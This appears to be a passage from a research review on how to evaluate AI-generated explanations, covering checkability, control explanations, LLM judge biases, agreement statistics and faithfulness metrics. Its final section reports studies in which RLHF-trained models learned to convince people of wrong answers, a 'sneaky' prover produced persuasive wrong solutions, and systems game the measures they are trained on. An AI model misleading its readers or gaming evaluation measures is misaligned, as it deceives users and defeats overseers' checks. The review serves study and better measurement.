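Fok and Weld propose that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let the reader verify the answer. Suppose an AI's answer is that a large maze has a path to the exit. Finding the path could take several minutes, but if the explanation is a drawing of the path, anyone can quickly check that it doesn't cross a wall. For this purpose, the drawing doesn't have to be faithful to how the AI found its answer.

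The same kind of explanation can let readers check the answer to one question but not to another. If a model highlights a sentence in a trusted source that says Einstein was born in Ulm, the reader knows that the answer is right. If it highlights the words that made it classify a film review as positive, the reader learns something about the model but can't tell from those words alone whether the classification is right, because the rest of the review may be negative.

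When checking is easy, even a weak system can help. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies half of a set of images correctly and an AI that classifies only 10 percent correctly. If the explanations let her recognize all the AI's correct answers, she can accept those and classify the other images herself. Her expected accuracy is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50, or 55 percent.

Fok and Weld also sorted 29 tasks from published experiments by whether their explanations were checkable. In the five tasks with checkable explanations, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. However, the results were already public when Fok and Weld sorted the tasks, which may have influenced which explanations they considered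 checkable.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea more directly by varying how much effort it took to check the AI's answer. They ran five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which a simulated AI picked one of four exits from a maze, usually with 80 percent accuracy. In the first experiment, highlighting the AI's path reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not in 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 mazes. Small mazes take little effort to solve, so the highlighted path saves little work.

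In further experiments, over-reliance fell more when explanations were easier to check. A highlighted path, for example, is easier to check than written directions such as "left, up, right". Over-reliance also fell when correct answers earned more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and that blind acceptance is a choice rather than an unavoidable bias.

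Whenever the AI was wrong in the mazes, its path went through a wall, so a careful reader could always find the error. But a language model's explanation of a wrong answer may contain no visible mistake, or one that only an expert would notice.

The 2026 experiments mostly fit the hypothesis:

| Task | Could readers check the answer cheaply? | Effect of explanations | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used-car prices | No, since the explanations gave no new evidence about the car | Readier acceptance | Yes |
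| Income and course results | No, since the facts shown did not settle the outcome | Readier acceptance | Yes |
| Entrance exam problems | In principle, but the steps were hard for these readers | Possibly a small improvement | Unclear |
| LSAT questions | Yes, by comparing the argument with the question | More agreement and more recovery | Mostly |
| Visual puzzles | Only by translating words into shapes | No gain in accuracy | Yes |
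| Fact-checking | Yes, but the documents already allowed this | Less reading, equally good judgments | Yes |

Checkability alone doesn't account for how students did with the human experts' explanations of the LSAT questions. Students could presumably check these against the question too, yet those who saw them scored only 55.5 percent, 17 points below those who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations. How clearly an explanation is written, or how much of the solution it covers, may also matter.

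Researchers can also too easily decide after an experiment that its explanations must have been hard to check. To avoid this, they could first ask a separate group of readers to check each explanation, and record how long the readers take and how often they are right. They could then use these results to predict which explanations will help in the main experiment.

Readers also have to check well. Checking the cited sources seems to have made a wrong answer more convincing to some of the dermatology physicians whom Chanda and colleagues tested.

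### Explanations that give both sides or express uncertainty

Showing readers arguments both for and against an answer may help them judge it without making them more likely to accept it. In the false-trust study, people who saw arguments on both sides accepted 57 percent of all answers, the same as people who saw no explanation, but they were somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who saw only arguments in favour accepted 66 percent.

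Two-sided explanations also have a drawback, because the model has to argue against its right answers too. People accepted 68 percent of right answers with two-sided explanations and 75 percent with the full chain of thought. The experiment was small enough that this difference may be due to chance, but a larger experiment should check whether the counterarguments lead people to reject right answers.

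Explanations of uncertainty have so far helped less. In the fact-checking experiment, people who read why the model was uncertain used its verdicts slightly less often, whether right or wrong, than people who read reasons for the verdict. The differences weren't statistically significant, and even if real, they would show greater caution rather than better judgment. Some participants found these explanations contradictory and confusing.

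The certainty score had a clearer effect. People used 62.6 percent of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5 percent of those with low certainty. But Warren and colleagues had balanced the claims so that the model was right equally often at both levels, so favoring the high-certainty verdicts couldn't help anyone find the errors.

Probabilities are useful only if they are lower when the model is wrong. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and showing them to students did not improve accuracy. On the visual puzzles, where the probabilities were more spread out, Cohen and colleagues tried a simple rule that replaced a student's answer with the AI's when the AI's most probable option was far enough ahead of its second. Accuracy rose from 60.5 to 69.5 percent. They applied the rule afterwards to existing answers, so it needs a new test, but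 the improvement suggests that people were not making full use of the probabilities.

Researchers have also tried to get people to think harder, for instance by making them wait before seeing an explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, an earlier study of such methods found that people accepted fewer wrong predictions but also fewer right ones. Participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so choosing a design by surveying user satisfaction would have led to the wrong choice.

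Contradictions within an explanation may be a more selective warning. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which such contradictions reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. A reader can notice that two statements conflict without knowing which is true, so this check doesn't require expertise in the subject.

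## Checking that the measure itself is sound

Before researchers trust a test of explanations, they should check that it can distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Suppose a predictor guesses a heart-disease model's verdicts correctly 70 percent of the time without explanations and 78 percent of the time with them. If any confident paragraph supporting the verdict would have added the same eight points, the gain doesn't show that the explanations reveal anything about the model.

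### Explanations with a known right score

The cheapest check is to run the test on explanations whose score the researchers can work out in advance:

| Control explanation | Expected accuracy | What a different result means |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, such as "The model considered the patient's details" | 70%, as with no explanation | The extra text alone changes the predictions |
| Swapped: the model's explanation for another patient with the same verdict | Close to 70% | The predictor is learning the model's general habits, not its reasons in this case |
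| Fluent but false: argues for the verdict from findings that experiments have ruled out | 70% or less | Persuasive writing is enough to raise the score |
| The true rule of a simple program, such as "high-risk if over 55" | Close to 100% | The predictor can't use even a perfect explanation, so low scores elsewhere mean little |

A swapped explanation may help for a good reason, because if a model gives weight to age for every patient, age will appear in its other explanations too.

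In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) ran the known-rule control on GPT-4 before using it as a predictor. Their benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions about topics such as ethical dilemmas. To predict a model's answer to a new question, they give GPT-4 ten similar questions with the model's answers and explanations, and GPT-4 estimates the probability that the model will answer "yes". For the control, they replaced the model with a formula that scored five phrases in each question, added up the weighted scores and converted the total into a probability.

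They measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true probability of "yes" is y and GPT-4's estimate is ŷ, the error is

y log(y ÷ ŷ) + (1 − y) log((1 − y) ÷ (1 − ŷ)).

A perfect estimate scores zero. If the formula gives 80 percent and GPT-4 estimates 50 percent, the error is about 0.19.

GPT-4's average error was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a rough description of the formula and 0.16 with the actual weights. GPT-4 could therefore use accurate explanations. However, the baseline without an explanation was weak, since always guessing the average answer would have given an error of 0.41.

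Mills and colleagues then tested four kinds of explanation for two small language models, including the models' own accounts of their reasoning. Averaged over 12 topics, none did better than giving no explanation. The control makes this failure more informative, but it doesn't rule out a problem with the reader, GPT-4. The control explanations described the whole formula, while most of the real ones concerned a single answer, so GPT-4 might be able to use a table of weights but not a list of influential words.

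Another useful control is an explainer with no access to the system. Kim and colleagues tested one, a language model, on simple classifiers for diabetes, credit risk and reoffending. They measured how often an explanation correctly predicted whether a change to the input would raise or lower the classifier's output, so guessing would score 50 percent. The language model scored 74 percent, slightly above the 70 percent for the researchers' own method, which queried the classifiers. The language model presumably drew on the link between high glucose and diabetes, which the diabetes classifier had also learned.

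The researchers then removed the most important feature from each classifier and retrained it. The uninformed explainer's score fell to 60 or 68 percent (the paper gives both figures), while their own method scored 71 percent. So a high score on familiar data may reflect common knowledge about the subject rather than knowledge of the system.

When the readers are people, researchers should also include explanations that are only partly right. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gave people explanations that were 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent correct and had them practise predicting an AI's decisions over 20 trials with feedback. Only the group with fully correct explanations rose clearly above chance during practice. A test like this can detect a fully correct explanation, but it may not distinguish a mostly correct one from one that is little more than half correct.

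### Whether language models read as people do

Many of the prediction tests in earlier sections used language models as readers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave much the same test to models and people. In phase 1, readers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted its answer to the follow-up. In phase 2, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. In one example, GPT-4 answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up question was whether they could if they had the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

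The human readers were 28 student volunteers, who covered 50 starting questions with seven kinds of follow-up. The automatic readers, GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1, covered a larger set. Explanations raised people's accuracy by 2 points and GPT-4.1's by about 16.

Much of this difference comes from the scoring. People had to guess, but the models could say they couldn't make a prediction, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong prediction. The table shows how other ways of scoring would change GPT-4.1's results. Its figures are for GPT-4's chains of thought, averaged over the seven kinds of follow-up. The last two rows are calculated from the published rates.

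| Reader and scoring | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, who had to guess | 61.4% | 63.4% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1, "cannot guess" counted as wrong | 54.0% | 69.9% | 15.9 |
| GPT-4.1, "cannot guess" counted as half right | 72.0% | 79.3% | 7.3 |
| GPT-4.1, only questions it attempted | 84.3% | 86.0% | 1.7 |

GPT-4.1 attempted 64 percent of the questions without explanations and 81 percent with them. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted did not fall, so the explanations probably helped with some harder questions. But a gain of 16 points overstates how much the explanations would have helped if it had been required to answer every question.

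With explanations, people made 14 more correct predictions out of 700, a gain that could easily be chance. They saw the explanations only on their second look at the questions, so extra thought might also account for some of the gain. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations helped both kinds of reader, but the evidence for people is weak.

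People and models also differed over which questions the explanations helped with. People gained most when the follow-up included extra background facts, improving by 6 points, while GPT-4.1 improved by only 1. On follow-ups written by GPT-3.5, people did 2 points worse with explanations and GPT-4.1 did 21 points better. A stronger predictor isn't necessarily a better substitute for a human reader. GPT-4.1 made the same prediction as people about 57 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 about 60 percent, where random guessing would give 50 percent.

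### What LLM judges reward

An LLM judge that grades explanations directly never has to use them, so it can reward qualities that don't help a reader. *XAI-Arena* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of small statistical models on eight qualities. Its ratings correlated well (0.69) with those of 48 people, who rated only six explanations of a single case.

GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings did much worse when checked against an experiment. The researchers removed the features that each explanation ranked as most important and measured how much the model's output changed. The correlation between this change and GPT-5.4's ratings was −0.13. GPT-5.4 could not run the model, so it had to base its ratings on little more than the explanation and the name of the method that produced it. The choice of method accounted for about 87 percent of the variation in these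 ratings, so GPT-5.4 may have been rating methods by their reputation. Researchers could test this by attaching a well-known method's name to a scrambled explanation.

Kim and colleagues found a similar problem in their game experiment. An LLM judge initially gave the explanations 0.99 out of 1 for both relevance and fluency, although only 17 percent of the predictions based on them were right. Adding a step that checked each claim against the game-playing model greatly improved the predictions but barely changed the ratings.

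LLM judges also tend to prefer longer explanations, as do people. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), word count correlated with ratings at 0.51 for LLM judges and 0.46 for people. Longer explanations may sometimes deserve their higher ratings, so the correlation alone doesn't prove a bias. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) adjusts for length by estimating which explanation the judge would prefer if both were equally long. It compared explanations built from the most common steps in many reasoning attempts with randomly chosen alternatives that led to the same answer. After the adjustment, Claude Opus 5.5 was estimated to prefer the explanations built from common steps 61 percent of the time.

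A judge model can also favour whichever text comes first or last, or text from its own model family. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) recommends randomizing the order and using judges from other families. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests running each comparison again with the order reversed, and declaring a tie or asking a person if the verdict changes.

Judges differ in how much they favour explanations from their own model family. Among the predictors Mayne and colleagues used, Gemma seemed to do relatively well with explanations from Gemma models, the two OpenAI predictors showed no such tendency, and Gemini did relatively poorly with explanations from its own family. Researchers therefore need to measure this bias for the judge they use.

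An LLM judge may not follow its instructions, even when they are detailed. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), LLM judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion such as coherence. Asking a judge for its reasons can bring its scores closer to people's, but none of the studies the paper reviews tested whether those reasons were faithful.

### Agreement, predictors and repeated measurements

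Two graders can agree often just because both give nearly everything the same mark. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If both graders pass 90 percent of explanations, they will agree 82 percent of the time by chance. If they actually agree 88 percent of the time, kappa is 0.06 ÷ 0.18, or only 0.33. The titled chess players who compared explanations agreed 63 percent of the time, against an expected 50 percent, which gives a kappa of 0.26.

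In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, people disagreed with one another much more than LLM judges did. Models with similar training may share the same mistakes, so the judges' agreement doesn't show that they are more accurate. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that LLM judges matched people better on qualities that people agreed about. If a judge and a person disagree, the criterion may be too vague.

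The result of a prediction test also depends on which predictor is used. Mayne and colleagues checked whether their five predictors ranked the 18 models alike, using Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement. W was 0.75, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.69 between pairs of predictors, so using all five is safer than relying on one. W rose to 0.95 when they compared groups of four predictors, but any two such groups share three members and would agree closely anyway.

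The choice of baseline can matter even more. In the main experiment, the smallest Qwen model's explanations were the least useful of any model's. Mayne and colleagues then tried a baseline in which predictors didn't see the model's original answer, and the smallest model showed the largest gain in its family. It gives almost the same answer to every question, so seeing one answer and its explanation reveals most of its behaviour. The wording of the prompt made little difference. When the researchers addressed Qwen 3 32B as a diagnosis assistant, a physician or a cardiologist, its normalized gain across the heart disease dataset and two others ranged from 26 to 30 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

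Finally, a large number of judgments can hide a small experiment. Hong and Roth's 700 human predictions in each phase came from 28 people, or about 25 per person. If one person's answers have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, these 700 predictions are worth only about

700 ÷ (1 + 24 × 0.1) ≈ 206

independent ones, and the standard error of the accuracy nearly doubles, from 1.8 to 3.4 points. The same 50 starting questions also recur throughout, which adds further uncertainty.

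A clustered bootstrap can account for this. Researchers draw 28 people at random from the original 28, allowing repeats, keep all the answers from each person drawn, and recalculate the result. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95 percent of the results is the 95 percent confidence interval. If the findings are supposed to apply to new questions as well, researchers should also resample whole questions. Mayne and colleagues used clustering to account for several predictors answering the same questions.

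### Whether different measures agree

Sound measures of faithfulness should usually prefer the same explanations. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tested seven measures on pairs of explanations in which the faithful one was known.

Researchers made two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose one version has Berlin as the capital of France and the other has London. Both answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A measure's "diagnosticity" is the share of such pairs in which it scores the explanation higher for the version it is faithful to. Guessing would get 0.5.

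The table covers five measures for chains of thought on two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

| What the measure does | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma | Multi-step, Qwen | Multi-step, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords the reasoning; the answer should stay the same | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Replaces the reasoning with dots; the answer should change | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
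| Cuts the reasoning short; the answer should change | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Inserts mistakes; the answer should change | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Compares which input words affect the answer and the explanation | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

No measure was significantly better than guessing on every task, and on multi-step questions none was. Replacing the reasoning with dots worked well for Qwen on simple facts, but for Gemma on the same task it usually rated the unfaithful explanation as more faithful. Rewording was the most consistent measure. It scored slightly above 0.5 every time, but the difference was statistically significant in only five of eight tests. Those eight include tests on a fourth task, about analogies, that the table omits.

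Two other measures, random word insertion and a prediction test, scored close to zero, mostly because Zaman and Srivastava counted ties as failures. Both measures usually gave the two explanations in a pair the same score. A measure that always tied would score zero under this rule, but 0.5 if ties counted as half. Zaman and Srivastava's prediction test also concerned the original answer, while Mayne and colleagues' concerns a related case, so the result is weak evidence about Mayne and colleagues' method.

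The pairs may also contain errors. In the main experiment, the researchers tried to change the model's beliefs by stating new facts in the prompt, but the model may not use those facts. They therefore tested whether the supposedly faithful explanation was less surprising to the model than the other one. It nearly always was for simple facts, but less than half the time for analogies.

Different measures have also led to different conclusions about whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. Siegel and colleagues found that they do, while Mayne and colleagues cite two studies, using other measures, that found mixed and negative trends. Even similar tests can rank explanations differently. In Hong and Roth's test of people and models, justifications written after the answer helped the automatic readers slightly more than chains of thought did, but in their later experiment with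 Wikipedia passages, chains of thought helped far more.

Ratings and performance can also diverge. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people tried to identify which of four goals a game-playing system was pursuing. The explanations with the second-highest accuracy received the lowest ratings. That accuracy was 35 percent, not reliably above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

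Averaging conflicting measures would only hide the disagreement. Researchers should first check whether the measures address different questions, as ratings and prediction tests do. If two measures are meant to address the same question, researchers can test both on pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations, like Zaman and Srivastava's, to see which one works on the system at hand.

### What happens when developers train on the measure

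A measure that passes all these checks can still fail once developers train a system to score well on it. The system may learn whatever raises the score, including tricks that no ordinary explanation uses.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the danger of using the wrong reader. The researchers trained a model to write explanations that help people decide whether a human or an AI wrote a text, using a simulator of readers' decisions in place of real people. One version of the simulator learned from human decisions and another from a language model's.

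| What people saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Text only | 50.2% |
| Explanations from an ordinary prompt | 51.2% |
| Explanations trained on a language model's decisions | 55.2% |
| Explanations trained on human decisions | 63.8% |

Given explanations from before training, a language model playing the reader was right 76.4 percent of the time, while people were close to chance. A developer who tested only the language model would have concluded that the explanations already worked.

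Using human readers doesn't remove the problem if the model is rewarded for their approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with rewards based on human preferences, then had people check the models' answers to reading questions and programming problems under time pressure. Training made the models better at convincing people they were right but no better at the tasks, and people accepted more of their wrong answers.

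Training for legibility can work better if it includes attempts to deceive the reader. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to check solutions to school maths problems. They rewarded a "helpful" model when the checker accepted its correct solutions and a "sneaky" model when the checker accepted its wrong ones. As training went on, people under time pressure became better at judging the helpful model's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky model's. So training methods that make honest solutions easier to check can also produce more convincing wrong ones.

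Better metrics only partly solve this. Siegel and colleagues' phi-CCT blocks only the simplest way of gaming a mention test, and rewarding smooth prose could remove the signs of difficulty that Tao values in proofs. Developers should therefore keep at least one measure, and some human readers, out of training. If the training score rises and the other results don't, the model has probably learned to score higher without explaining better. After training, developers should also test the measure again on the control explanations, adding new false ones written by the trained model.

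### What to report

A study of explanations should report:

- the question it asks, who or what wrote the explanations, who read them, and exactly which text the researchers scored;
- results without an explanation and for each control, next to the main result;
- how the researchers chose the test questions, and how often the system's answer changed;
- refusals and skipped questions separately from wrong answers;
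- the name, version and prompt of every LLM judge or predictor, with separate results for each;
- agreement between raters, corrected for chance, and a comparison with people who had the same choices as the automatic readers;
- the number of people, questions and prompts as well as judgments, with confidence intervals that allow for repeated use of each;
- results on a second measure chosen in advance, even if they disagree with the first;
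- whether anyone used this measure, or a similar one, to train the explainer or to select its explanations;
- the explanations and individual predictions, so that others can score them differently.
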